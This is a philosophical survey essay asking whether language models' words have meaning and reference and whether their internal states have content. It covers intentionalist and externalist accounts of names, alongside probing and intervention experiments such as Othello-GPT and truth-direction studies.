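Entailment and sameness of value belong to what Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, calls inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text. Referential semantics concerns relations between words and the world. Søgaard speaks of weak reference where words are matched only with some representation of the world, such as the vectors of an image model, and of strong reference where they are matched with the world itself. He finds five positions in the literature:

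- Models have syntax and no semantics. He places Searle, and Bender and Koller, here.
- Models have inferential semantics only, as Piantadosi and Hill hold.
- Models also have referential semantics, because the structure of their internal states resembles the structure of what the words are about.
- Models have both, but their words refer because the models take part in a chain of communication with people.
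- Base models have inferential semantics only, while chat models may acquire reference by learning from human feedback.

Søgaard defends a sixth position, that base and chat models have both kinds of semantics because of their internal structure and their connections with people. He thinks the first two positions hardly differ. Models are too small to memorise more than a fraction of their training text, so they have to predict, and predicting well requires something like the knowledge that buying a car means buying a vehicle. He suspects that sceptics who call this "syntax" are mostly disagreeing about a word.

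But his standard for inferential semantics is low. He requires only a "world model", by which he means a broad network of concepts whose relations people can partly interpret, and he says that a database such as WordNet can be one. Nobody supposes that WordNet understands anything, so a sceptic could accept that models have inferential semantics in this sense and still deny that they understand.

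Søgaard cites alignment experiments as evidence that models learn more than the inferential relations between words. In these experiments, researchers map word vectors learned from English onto vectors learned from another language, without using any translated pairs, and then use the mapping to produce a dictionary. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only syntax or inferential semantics. But two languages whose speakers live in similar ways should have similar networks of inferences, and a match between those networks would be enough to produce the dictionary. Alignment between words and images is better evidence, because the images come from outside language.

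Alignment also shows how someone could undo an exchange of labels. If an image model puts two kinds of thing close together and a third far away, matching this pattern with our three nouns would reveal which word stands for the vehicle. We could tell "cat" from "dog" only by the difference between 0.07 and 0.05, but with thousands of words there are many more relations to compare and far fewer ways to fit them together. This gives us weak reference, and the researcher, not the text-only model, has the images and makes the comparison.

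Søgaard argues that the fifth position leads to absurdity. Suppose a base model is so good at conversation that feedback training changes none of its parameters. The base model and the chat model would be identical, yet only one of them would refer, and the same would be true of all their copies on the internet. Many philosophers would accept this. A perfect forgery may be physically identical to a banknote, but only the banknote is money, because of where it came from. Søgaard has a stronger argument against relying on history alone. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same connection with human authors as a good model, but it would be strange to say it understood their words.

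### Semantic or only statistical?

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, objects to all attempts to find understanding in systems trained on patterns of occurrence. Her Functioning Criterion holds that a system understands only if we can explain what it does by what its states mean. It isn't enough for those states to carry information about meaning by correlating with it. People use words systematically, so the statistics of words correlate strongly with their meanings, and a system that tracked only the statistics would still produce text that looks meaningful. Titus calls this explanation of the text the Statistical Hypothesis and prefers it because it is simpler.

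She illustrates it with systems that learn word vectors by predicting nearby words. These vectors can be used to complete analogies such as "Switzerland is to Swiss as Cambodia is to …" by adding and subtracting vectors and finding the nearest word, which should be "Cambodian". On an early test of meaning-related analogies, one of these systems was right 55% of the time. The vectors for the country and the nationality carry information about both, but the calculation works because the contexts in which "Switzerland" and "Swiss" appear are related in a similar way to those of "Cambodia" and "Cambodian".

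Word vectors can also reproduce a well-known human mistake. After reading that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice, many people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which cannot be true. Sudeep Bhatia found the same pattern in three sets of word vectors and suggested that similar representations may underlie human judgement. Titus replies that people who make this mistake are thinking about what feminists and bank tellers are like, whereas the vectors reflect only which words tend to occur with descriptions like Linda's.

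This reply is strong for word vectors but harder to apply to a language model that handles text it has never seen. The question "What is 48,317 plus 26,945?" may appear nowhere in a model's training text. To predict "75,262", the model then needs a procedure that gives the right answer for new numbers, and the obvious description of that procedure is that it adds. In such a case, the explanation that the model tracks the statistics of text is compatible with the explanation that it tracks the facts that shaped the text. Titus could answer that a pocket calculator also adds but understands nothing. She would be right, but this shows only that meeting her criterion isn't sufficient for understanding, and she never claimed it was. It doesn't show that language models fail to meet the criterion.

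Titus agrees that the answer depends on how a trained network works inside. A researcher could propose a causal model in which certain states stand for certain meanings, find those states in the network, change them, and see whether the output changes as predicted. When she wrote, the best example used a model trained on hand-labelled sentences to detect the structure in question, so it revealed little about models trained only to predict text. Her preference for the Statistical Hypothesis was reasonable on the evidence of 2023, but it is a default that experiments on newer models could overturn.

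### Images, tools and rewards

Most of the arguments so far concern systems that have only text, but current models are often trained on images too. A model trained on captioned photographs can learn that "cat" goes with pictures of cats. The people who say "car" for cats would caption their photographs differently, so the model could detect the swapped labels. An octopus with a camera and captioned photographs could probably find the coconut. Harnad's dictionary reader could also use such photographs to connect words to things instead of only to other words, at least for words that name visible things.

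Searle had already considered adding a camera and motors. In his version of this "robot reply", some of the Chinese characters that reach the man in the room come from a television camera, and some that he hands back move the robot's limbs. The man knows none of this and goes on matching shapes, so Searle concludes that the robot understands no more than before. He notes that by adding causal relations with the world, the reply concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. But the reply also makes the man's ignorance weaker evidence against understanding, because certain characters do come from a camera pointed at a hamburger, and a theory that ties meaning to causes doesn't require him to know that.

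Titus extends her objection to images, even though a photograph can share features with what it shows and so might make a model sensitive to the things themselves. She points out that a dollar bill has square corners but its outline in most photographs is some other shape, depending on the angle, so the model will track whatever complex pattern of pixels goes with the caption "dollar bill". This proves less than she suggests, because human eyes face the same difficulty. We see the bill as rectangular from many angles because our visual system allows for the angle, and whether a model does something similar is again a question about its internal workings. Titus also cites the image generator DALL-E 2, which failed in all ten attempts to draw a red ball on a blue pyramid behind a car above a toaster, though that system dates from 2022.

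A search engine mostly gives a model more text, whereas a program interpreter can compute the values of many expressions in code. The learner Merrill described in 2021 had to infer from assertions whether two expressions were equal, but a model with an interpreter can run them in a particular context and read the result. It therefore has access to what the expressions in that part of its vocabulary stand for.

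Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, depends similarly on where the reward comes from. Titus examined an early model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences. Its score for truthfulness doubled, but nearly all the gain came from replacing wrong answers with replies such as "I have no comment". OpenAI said that this training, as used for ChatGPT, had no source of truth. Developers now also reward models for results that software can check, such as a correct answer in mathematics or a program that passes its tests. These rewards do supply a standard of correctness in those areas.

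A standard of correctness does not by itself give words a subject matter. A chess program can learn from wins and losses alone, but however well it plays, the black king stands for nothing. A model rewarded for valid formal proofs could be in the same position as Frege's player, with a prize for reaching theorem 71. If a model is instead rewarded for finding a particular file on a computer or guiding a robot to a cup, its success depends on the object the words are about, and a model that mixed up which word names which object would fail.

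## Do a model's words refer if it intends nothing by them?

In Grindrod's version of Hilary Putnam's example, an ant happens to trace "Nero played while Rome burned" on a beach. The ant has said nothing about Nero. It would have left the same track even if Nero or the English language had never existed. A language model asked about the great fire of Rome might reply with the same sentence, and it may have no more intention of talking about Nero than the ant has. But the model writes "Nero" because the people who wrote its training text used that name, which they learned from a long line of earlier writers that leads back to the emperor. If he had been called something else, the model would very probably have written that name instead.

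Even if this connection lets the word refer to Nero, the model may not be referring to anyone. Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* gives the example of a neighbour who says "That deerhound is beautiful" about a dog that is really a wolfhound. She is referring to the wolfhound (speaker's reference), although her word stands for a different breed (semantic reference). A system that intends nothing might be incapable of speaker's reference and still produce words that refer, so the philosophers who defend reference in models mostly defend only semantic reference.

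### Why intentions might be necessary

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye deny that models achieve even semantic reference. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they defend an argument with two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has the right kind of intentions.
2. Language models cannot have intentions of that kind.

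It follows that a model's outputs have no literal meaning, so its "Nero" refers to nobody.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case for requiring intentions begins with ambiguous words. A woman named Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they take her to mean that. Most people would still judge her statement false, which suggests that her own intention determines what "bat" means here. Similarly, "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and false if she is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a model writes such a sentence and intends neither comparison, there is no fact about what it has said.

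They extend the argument to all words by pointing out that marks have no meaning by themselves and could belong to infinitely many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. A speaker has to pick out one set of conventions, and they think she does this through intentions and beliefs, which need not be conscious. Sita implicitly intends to talk about the animal because a thought containing her concept of that animal explains why she says "bat".

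The extension is less convincing than the examples. An intention may be necessary to choose between two meanings a word already has in English, but that doesn't show the word needs one to have them. Following Emma Borg, Grindrod points out that people's intentions may have helped establish a convention that others can now follow without forming any such intention.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that a model's use of "tall" is indeterminate unless it is "piggy-backing" on the user's prompt. This concession matters a great deal for chatbots, because almost everything they write is a reply to a prompt. If Malik's babysitter asks whether he is tall for his age, her question supplies the comparison that the model does not intend.

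### Why models might lack the intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue, for several reasons, that models lack even implicit intentions of the right kind. The letters of "bat" enter the network as the same vector whichever meaning the writer had in mind. Transformers can also process images, proteins and brain scans, and nothing in the vectors indicates that they encode language. Training rewards predicting tokens, so if a model has any implicit intention, it is to predict the next token.

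They also compare how people and models answer questions. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which train goes there and chooses words to express that belief. A model usually picks each token partly at random, and the possible continuations need not share a meaning, so it can give inconsistent answers to the same question.

The argument about "bat" applies only at the network's input. Attention then gives the word one vector in a passage about caves and another in a passage about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to show that these later vectors cannot do what Sita's two concepts do. They object that any set of vectors has infinitely many interpretations, but someone could say the same about the activity of Sita's neurons. We need to study trained networks to find out what the later vectors do, so the premise that models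 lack the right intentions is less secure than their design makes it look.

### Could meaningless text be informative?

On one conceptual-role view, a speaker means conjunction by "and" if she is disposed to infer "A and B" from A and B, and to infer each of them from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic circuit can have the same structure, giving a high voltage only when both inputs are high, without meaning anything. They say the structure amounts to conjunction only if A and B express propositions, and they deny that a model's sentences do. Because this reply relies on their main argument, a conceptual-role theorist who thinks the rest of a model's vocabulary also gets its meaning from its role has no reason to accept the reply.

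Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute the appearance of meaning to the reader's pretence. If a reader found "A bat is stuck in the window" traced in the sand by an ant, she would automatically read it as though a competent speaker had written it. They call the meaning she attributes to the track "ersatz meaning". Similarly, when a chatbot uses the word "bat" in reply to a question about flying mammals, the reader takes it to mean the animal because this makes the reply relevant and likely to teach her something. She can acquire a true belief this way, but the reply is not testimony because nobody has asserted anything.

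This explains how a reader chooses an interpretation, but not why the reply is so often true under that interpretation. An ant's track, if read as a statement, would be true only by luck. To explain a chatbot's reliability, we must mention that the people who wrote its training text used "bat" to refer to bats and knew something about the animals. If the chatbot's connection to those people is strong enough to explain why its output is informative, it may also be strong enough to give the output meaning.

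Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a model with a photocopier. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has a meaning, although the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this because the copier preserves what Carson wrote, but they object that a model writes new text. They add that models are not sensitive to meaning, because training would have produced the same model and outputs if people had spoken a language with English grammar but wildly different meanings. Yet a photocopier would also have produced the same marks, and they allow that its copies have a meaning. The analogy's weakness is instead that a model combines the usage of millions of writers, so no single writer's intention can settle what "bat" means in a new sentence.

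### Reference through a word's history

The most influential reply to the demand for intentions comes from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts its user may not know. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a man named Luke who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which states that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel actually proved this. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about "Peano" is true of Gödel. So the name refers to Peano because Luke has joined a community whose use of it leads back to Peano, not because of what Luke believes.

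Putnam made a similar argument about "water". He imagined a planet like ours except that the liquid in its lakes, which its inhabitants call "water", is XYZ, not H₂O. Their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O, even when nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. What a word refers to can also depend on experts, so someone who cannot tell elms from beeches still says something false if she calls an elm a beech.

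Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the forms of words have histories that connect them with particular things, whether or not a model can detect the connections. This is their answer to the objection that a model receives only those forms. It also offers an answer to the puzzle about communities that use "car" for cats and "cat" for cars. A model trained on their text could not detect that "car" stands for an animal, but its word "car" could still refer to cats because the word's history connects it with them.

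*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* argues that externalism may explain how a model's words are connected with earlier human uses, but does not fully describe how they refer. For example, many people and pets have been called Nero, and the history of the name does not show which of them a particular sentence is about.

Mandelkern and Linzen think it is crucial whether a model belongs to the relevant linguistic community. They take its ordinary-looking conversation as some evidence that it does, though they do not claim to have a decisive argument. Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not passed on the old reference. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such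 intention must be "lightweight", amounting to little more than taking part in a linguistic community, and that no clear argument shows that models lack it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that such a general intention could not select one meaning of "bat".

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose explaining reference without intentions. They hold that a name in an AI system can denote whatever was the dominant source of the information associated with that name in the training data. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a famous boxer might be the dominant source for "Muhammad", in which case a system that reports another Muhammad's credit score would be referring to the boxer. This is a good objection to giving each name a single, permanent bearer. But a bank's system would normally have the customer's record in its input, so an externalist could trace this use of "Muhammad" to the customer.

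### Can a model's design replace an intention?

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that models have no mental states and argues that names in their output refer anyway. He imagines Martha, who has been out of touch with the world for years and first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist. She has heard only the false claim that Obama was not born in the United States, yet she can ask who he is and whether he is still alive, and those questions are about him.

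Koch distinguishes the moment when Martha learns the name from her later uses of it. People use familiar names automatically, so he thinks later uses keep their reference unless the speaker decides to use the name differently. A model that cannot form intentions cannot make that decision. But when a speaker first learns a name, something has to ensure that she will use it as others have. Martha's intention can ensure this, and a model's design can take the place of that intention because developers build models to apply words as the training texts do. Kripke required an intention to exclude cases like the aardvark, and Koch argues that a design which excludes them serves the same purpose.

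Green objects that Koch's condition on later uses of a name is too weak. If a speaker told us that she had not intended to refer to anyone by "Barack Obama", we would doubt that she had been talking about him, even if she had never decided to use the name differently. Green thinks a speaker must at least implicitly intend to use the name as others do. He also doubts that models apply words "in just the same way" as people do in the training texts. Someone who calls a beach ball red may be looking at it, which a text-only model cannot do. But Koch's view requires only that the reference stay the same. A blind person can use "red" for the same colour as everyone else, though she doesn't apply the word by looking.

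Samuel Wheeler rejects the chains altogether. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, he argues that training uses people's posts only as data about word sequences. Someone could count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy while ignoring what Kant meant, and this would not connect the count to anything Kant referred to. The comparison understates how much training preserves, because many different books could share the same count of "and", whereas a model's parameters reflect in detail what people have written about Nero.

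Wheeler supports his objection with ChatGPT's description of how it works, although he acknowledges that this is not introspection. Such descriptions are weak evidence, and one that he prints sounds closer to Koch's view, because it describes ChatGPT's learned probabilities as maintaining the same causal continuity that secures reference for human speakers.

### Grammar, design and function

Green considers Koch's appeal to causal chains "needlessly controversial". It also does not cover words such as "every" and "not", which do not stand for things that someone could have named. Green relies instead on what J. L. Austin called a phatic act, in which a speaker utters words as words of a particular language, in accordance with its grammar. Green could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb. It would still mean that the dog barks, and he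 could say something true without knowing what he had said. Dust that settled in the same shape would not form words, because grammar would have had no influence on where it fell. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their usual meanings.

But sensitivity to grammar cannot be enough. Grindrod describes a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions stand for nothing. Even if the model followed the grammar perfectly, its sentences would be about nothing. A model's "Mbwa anabweka" is presumably about something because its training text came from people who spoke Swahili. Green's account therefore also needs a historical connection, though a much less detailed one than Koch's.

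In Wheeler's own account, a system's words get their meaning from the purposes of the people who build it. He and his son are both named Samuel, share an email account and receive automatic messages from the same bank. Each "Samuel" in these messages refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. Which one it refers to depends on the bank's general intentions and the forms the two men filled in. Similarly, a thermostat can display a truth about the temperature because someone designed it to. Wheeler thinks that what ChatGPT writes can be true or false because its developers designed it to give true answers, and that an exact duplicate that arose by accident would not produce truths.

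This account suits chat models better than base models, which developers train to predict false sentences as readily as true ones. A general purpose also doesn't determine whom each name refers to. At the bank, a form connects "Samuel" with a customer, but for "Nero" the only comparable connection is through the training text. Wheeler suggests that ChatGPT treats names rather like detailed descriptions. But if a model had read only Luke's sentence about Peano, the description would pick out Gödel, not Peano. Design intentions therefore seem insufficient without the historical connections that Wheeler plays down.

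Grindrod applies two theories that explain meaning by an existing system of language use. The first is Gareth Evans's account of naming practices. Each name is associated with a body of public information. Producers can add to this information because they deal directly with the name's bearer, and consumers use the name by drawing on it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of "Aristotle", and Grindrod thinks models are consumers of every name they use. He cites tests in which models trained only on prediction could tell whether a name belonged to a person, place or organisation. Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a naming practice, partly to settle which bearer of a shared name they meant. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that the later conversation may settle this instead. The claim that models are only consumers needs updating for systems that have cameras or can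 open files, since these systems have some direct access to the things they name.

On the second theory, Ruth Millikan's, words are conventions that survive because they are useful to both speakers and hearers. Statements survive because they tend to give hearers true beliefs. A particular use of a word gets its function from the earlier uses it descends from, so it can have a meaning without any accompanying mental state. The ant's "Nero" has no such ancestry, but a model's does, because the name's function helps to explain where people wrote it, and therefore where the model produces it. Grindrod denies that this holds for a simple program that chooses each word based only on the one before. But if a photocopier can produce meaningful copies while being sensitive only to shapes, it is hard to see why the program should be different.

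### Nero and a historian who never existed

Suppose a model writes, "According to the historian Quintus Velarius, Nero played while Rome burned." Nero was real, but the model has made up Velarius. Of the philosophers discussed here, only Koch considers names that a model introduces, so most of the verdicts on Velarius in this table are inferences from their accounts.

| Account | "Nero" | "Quintus Velarius" |
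|---|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Refers to nobody, but readers pretend that it refers to the emperor | Refers to nobody, but readers may pretend that it refers to a historian |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Refers to the emperor if the model belongs to the community that uses the name | Refers to nobody, because the name has no history leading to a bearer |
| Koch | Refers to the emperor, because training continues the chain | Refers to nobody, because the model has neither inherited the name nor introduced it by a description |
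| Green | Refers to the emperor by linguistic convention | Is grammatically a name, but no convention gives it a bearer |
| Wheeler | Refers to the emperor, because the system works as its designers intended | Refers to nobody, because the system has failed to work as intended |
| Grindrod, using Evans | Refers to the emperor, because the model draws on an existing practice | Refers to nobody, because there is no practice to draw on |
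| Grindrod, using Millikan | Refers to the emperor, because this use descends from earlier ones | Has no ancestry as a name, although the sentence still has the function of informing readers |

A user who checks the answer will want to say that the model was writing about a real emperor and an imaginary historian. On the accounts on which "Nero" refers, the user can say this directly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that neither name refers, so they have to describe the difference as one within the reader's pretence. Their description is consistent, but they must then use the pretence to explain everything that reference would otherwise explain.

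The sentence about Velarius is still intelligible, though. A librarian could understand it well enough to search for Velarius's books and report that no such historian existed. Mandelkern and Linzen remark that nearly everyone agrees that meaning requires reference, but if we applied this strictly to every name, the sentence would be meaningless.

Koch finds it plausible that a model could introduce a new name that refers. If a model writes, "Let's call the first person who noticed the fire Prima," then "Prima" would refer to whoever noticed the fire first. A user can also introduce a name. If she mentions her tortoise Agrippina, the chatbot's "Agrippina" can inherit its reference from hers, but only within that chat unless the developers train on the conversation.

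"Quintus Velarius" is different, because the model presents him as someone who already had that name. Suppose the model adds that Velarius wrote the *Annals*, which Tacitus wrote. If names worked as descriptions, "Velarius" might refer to Tacitus. Koch's account gives the more natural result that the model has credited Tacitus's book to someone who never existed.

We also cannot find what a name now refers to simply by following its history back to the beginning. As Wheeler notes, Kripke observed that "Santa Claus" goes back to an ancient saint but now names a fictional character. A model that writes "Santa Claus lives at the North Pole" is not making a false claim about the saint.

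### Borrowed reference and understanding

If "Nero" refers in the model's sentence, the sentence is about the emperor, and it is false if he did not play while Rome burned. A reader can believe it, dispute it or look for evidence against it, as she could a sentence in a book. This would refute the claim that models produce only shapes that resemble sentences.

Even if a model's words refer, that would not be evidence that the model understands its sentences. Green's Swahili sentence means that the dog barks even if he has no idea what it means, and a photocopier that copies *Silent Spring* understands none of it. Externalists can explain how words in a model's output refer because they do not require the user of a word to know what it stands for. For Frege, a name contributes its sense, not its bearer, to a thought, so a historical connection with the emperor would not by itself give a model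 any sense to grasp.

A failure to refer also would not show that a model lacks the abilities we associate with understanding. Wheeler's accidental duplicate of a language model would respond to every prompt exactly as the original does. If its words refer to nothing, this is only because of how it came to exist. Someone who thinks understanding consists in what a system can do would have to say that both machines understand equally well.

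Martha has borrowed the name "Obama" and also understands what she says with it. She knows almost nothing about him, but she can wonder whether the one thing she has heard is true, look for evidence, and change her mind. A model may have borrowed the name in much the same way, but to find out whether it can also do these things, we have to examine the model, not the history of the word.

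## Do a model's internal states have content?

A language model's activations are the numbers in the vectors it computes for a particular text. They exist only while the model processes that text, whereas its weights, the learned numbers in its matrices, stay the same from one text to the next. If a pattern of activations has content, it could be wrong. For example, a pattern that represents the subject as plural would be correct for "The keys to the cabinet" but wrong for "The key to the cabinet".

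In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein compare the leading philosophical theories of representation with experiments on trained networks. They mostly consider theories that explain representation by physical processes, since it is hard to say whether a machine could have content if content depends on conscious experience. They argue there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leave open whether models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

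### Probes and interventions

Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. Fred Dretske held that a system can represent something only if it carries information about it. On his strict definition, a state carries the information that p if p is certain given that state and suitable background conditions. Other theorists require only that the state make p more probable.

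Researchers look for information in a network with a probe. Suppose they want to know whether the activations at "cabinet" carry information about the number of the subject. They run the model on many sentences, record the vector x at one layer, and label each sentence singular or plural. They then train a separate classifier to predict the label from x alone. The simplest kind, a linear probe, learns a vector w and a number b and computes

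s = w · x + b

A linear probe for grammatical number computes s = w · x + b, where x is a vector of the model's activations and w and b are learned from labelled sentences. It answers "plural" if s is positive and "singular" if s is negative. In a simplified example with two activations, if w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 1), then s = 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, so the probe answers "plural". If it also answers correctly for new sentences, the activations carry information about number. Researchers have to choose their examples carefully because, as Beckmann and Queloz point out, a probe meant to detect politicians may really detect politics, or people in general, if the texts without politicians also lack politics or people.

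Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. The activations might only preserve the input, and the probe might have learned to calculate the answer from it. Or the model might compute the answer but never use it. Carrying information also isn't enough for representation, because, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* notes, every effect carries information about its cause.

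Jerry Fodor required that a representation also help cause what the system does. Researchers test this by changing the activations. In our example, they could subtract 0.64w from x, which gives (1.08, −1.56) and changes s from 8 to −8. They would then let the model continue from the altered vector. If "is" becomes more probable than "are" and the model's other predictions remain sensible, the model was using what the probe found. Goldstein and Levinstein cite successful interventions of this kind on grammatical number and on facts models have learned.

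A newer method replaces the probe with a language model. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) train this model, which they call an activation oracle, to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein say that oracles can detect changes that further training has made to a model, including harmful ones. They also think the method partly answers the worry that a probe may find information the model doesn't use. But an oracle is far more powerful than a linear probe, so it is harder to rule out that the oracle computed the answer itself. We would still need an intervention to find out what the model being studied does with the information.

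### A network that plays Othello

The best-known experiments concern Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change many squares, so a person given only a list of moves has to work through the game to tell who holds a square.

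Li's group trained the network to predict the next move from lists such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It nearly always predicted legal moves. The researchers also picked one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training. The network still nearly always predicted legal moves in those games, though it could not have memorised them.

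The group then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes made many errors, but probes with an extra layer had an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activations that represented a disc's colour, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board and not on the real one. This worked even for positions that no legal game could reach.

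Because the linear probes failed, sceptics could argue that the board was in Othello-GPT only in a weak sense. A climate simulation may have no variable for the jet stream, yet a classifier with enough information about weather could find the jet stream in its numbers. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues answered this by training linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player about to move. These probes were almost perfectly accurate. The change of viewpoint matters because a disc that is "mine" may be black on one turn and white on the next. To find its colour, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is. A linear probe cannot do this because neither fact alone favours either colour. A linear probe is also too simple to work out a position from a list of moves, so the network must have done so.

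The probes and interventions together are good evidence that Othello-GPT has states that represent the position. There is weaker evidence that it chooses moves using one coherent picture of the board. Beckmann and Queloz describe later work that found many narrow rules operating alongside the board representation. One rule updates certain squares only when A4 has just been played and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Some neurons track how long the game has lasted and favour moves that are common late in the game, such as those at the edge. Nanda's group also found that the network seemed to rely less on its board representation in the last few moves, when simpler rules may be enough.

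Othello is a closed game with no hidden information, so these results don't show that a model can keep track of the wider world. There is some evidence that models trained on ordinary text can do this. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes on Llama-2, Meta's family of models, to recover the locations of cities and landmarks and the dates of events. But in the same year Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that models could pass the usual tests for an internal model of a game or a city's streets even when that internal model was not fully coherent.

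### Structure and reasoning

According to structural theories, internal states represent things when the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested GPT-3, which had learned only from text, with grids of 0s that contained a single 1. After examples that used only northerly and easterly directions, it could also describe positions to the south and west. It adapted when the researchers rotated the scheme so that the words no longer referred to their usual directions. After examples that paired names for reds with numerical colour codes, it could predict the codes for blues. This suggests that direction and colour words were already related in GPT-3 much as directions and colours are. The evidence is indirect, though, because it comes from the model's answers, not its activations.

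Structure alone doesn't determine what a state is about. If we rotate an Othello board 180 degrees, D6 lands on E3, but the rules and the starting position stay the same. Othello-GPT's states would match the rotated board just as well as the original. A state is about D6 rather than E3 only because the token "D6" affects it in the right way. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a full theory of content may have to combine structural conditions with others.

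Fodor also thought that representations must affect behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence includes a 2024 study in which Adam Shai and colleagues trained transformers on symbols produced by a process with hidden states. An ideal observer would assign a probability to each hidden state and revise these probabilities after every symbol. The researchers found the same probabilities laid out geometrically in the transformers' activations. Although the transformers were trained only to predict the next symbol, their activations also held information about later ones.

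Other results fit ordinary reasoning less well. A model that has learned "A is B" may fail to conclude "B is A", a weakness researchers call the reversal curse. Goldstein and Levinstein say there may be no fact about how closely a system must follow ordinary patterns of reasoning to count as representing anything. Even a robot vacuum cleaner meets some of the conditions to some degree, but they claim that language models meet them to a much higher degree.

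### Error and function

A theory of content also has to explain mistakes. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, but certain drawings make them respond where there is no edge. On teleosemantic theories, the cells then misrepresent the scene, because their function is to detect edges. A state gets its function from whatever explains why natural selection or learning preserved it. Toads, for example, have visual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and these states survived because they helped toads catch flies.

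Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a kind of selection too, since it keeps the weights that reduce prediction error. Natural selection works on random mutations, while the training algorithm calculates which changes will help, but they see no reason this difference should matter to a theory of function.

It is harder to say which functions training creates. If training rewards only token prediction, a state's function may be only to track text. This difficulty underlies the vector grounding problem, a successor to Harnad's symbol grounding problem. The problem is to explain how a model's vectors could refer to things in the world, and not merely relate to other vectors, without depending on people to interpret them.

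Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who named the problem in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that people use "grounding" for several things. A system may link its representation of "dog" to an image of a dog, to other words such as "pet", to an entry in a database, or to what another speaker means by "dog". Each of these connects one representation with another, and we can ask what the second one refers to. Only what they call referential grounding connects a representation with dogs. They think a camera is unnecessary for solving the problem, and they conclude that adding one is not enough, because the vectors for images need grounding too.

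Their solution combines information with function. Text carries information about the world through the people who wrote it, and Coelho Mollo and Millière see models as a further link in that chain. To explain how an internal state gets a function, they imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one. If a state survives training on these preferences because it helps the model get the facts right, it acquires the function of tracking those facts, and it misrepresents them when it fails to track them.

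This works well for the imagined judges, but real judges can reward only what they believe to be accurate. If they all share a false belief, training will favour states that match the belief rather than the fact. We might then say that the states have the function of tracking what judges believe. The objection has less force where software can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. States about uncontroversial matters may also still track the facts, since judges are nearly always right about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that some internal states and outputs have meaning of their own, and they say that their argument doesn't address whether models understand anything.

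### Does a model mark what is true?

Believing that Paris is in France requires more than having a state with that content. A model may need the same state to deny the claim or attribute it to a character in a story. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model with beliefs might have to label claims internally as true or false and use these labels when generating text. Frege similarly distinguished grasping a thought from judging it to be true.

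In 2023 two groups argued that models do distinguish truth from falsity internally. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on the activations that true and false statements produced. Collin Burns and colleagues searched for a direction in the activations without telling the search which statements were true. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth-values, so if p(S) is the probability of truth that the probe reads off for S, it should satisfy

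p(S) + p(not-S) ≈ 1

Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected in 2024 that these studies were flawed. A direction that tracks truth is hard to identify because most of the true statements in a typical collection are also widely believed, so a classifier may have learned to detect widely believed statements instead of true ones. The equation doesn't exclude this, because negating a widely believed statement usually produces one that few people believe. To separate the two, researchers need statements that are true but widely disbelieved, and they need to know which statements the model itself treats as true. Even a direction that matched the truth perfectly would not amount to judgement unless the model used it to determine what it asserts. Herrmann and Levinstein have since concluded that the evidence does not settle whether models have beliefs.

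### Beliefs as a way of predicting behaviour

Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson judge whether a system has beliefs by how well attributing them explains its behaviour, not by examining its activations. They attribute beliefs and desires together, because taking an umbrella is evidence that someone believes it will rain only if we also assume she wants to stay dry.

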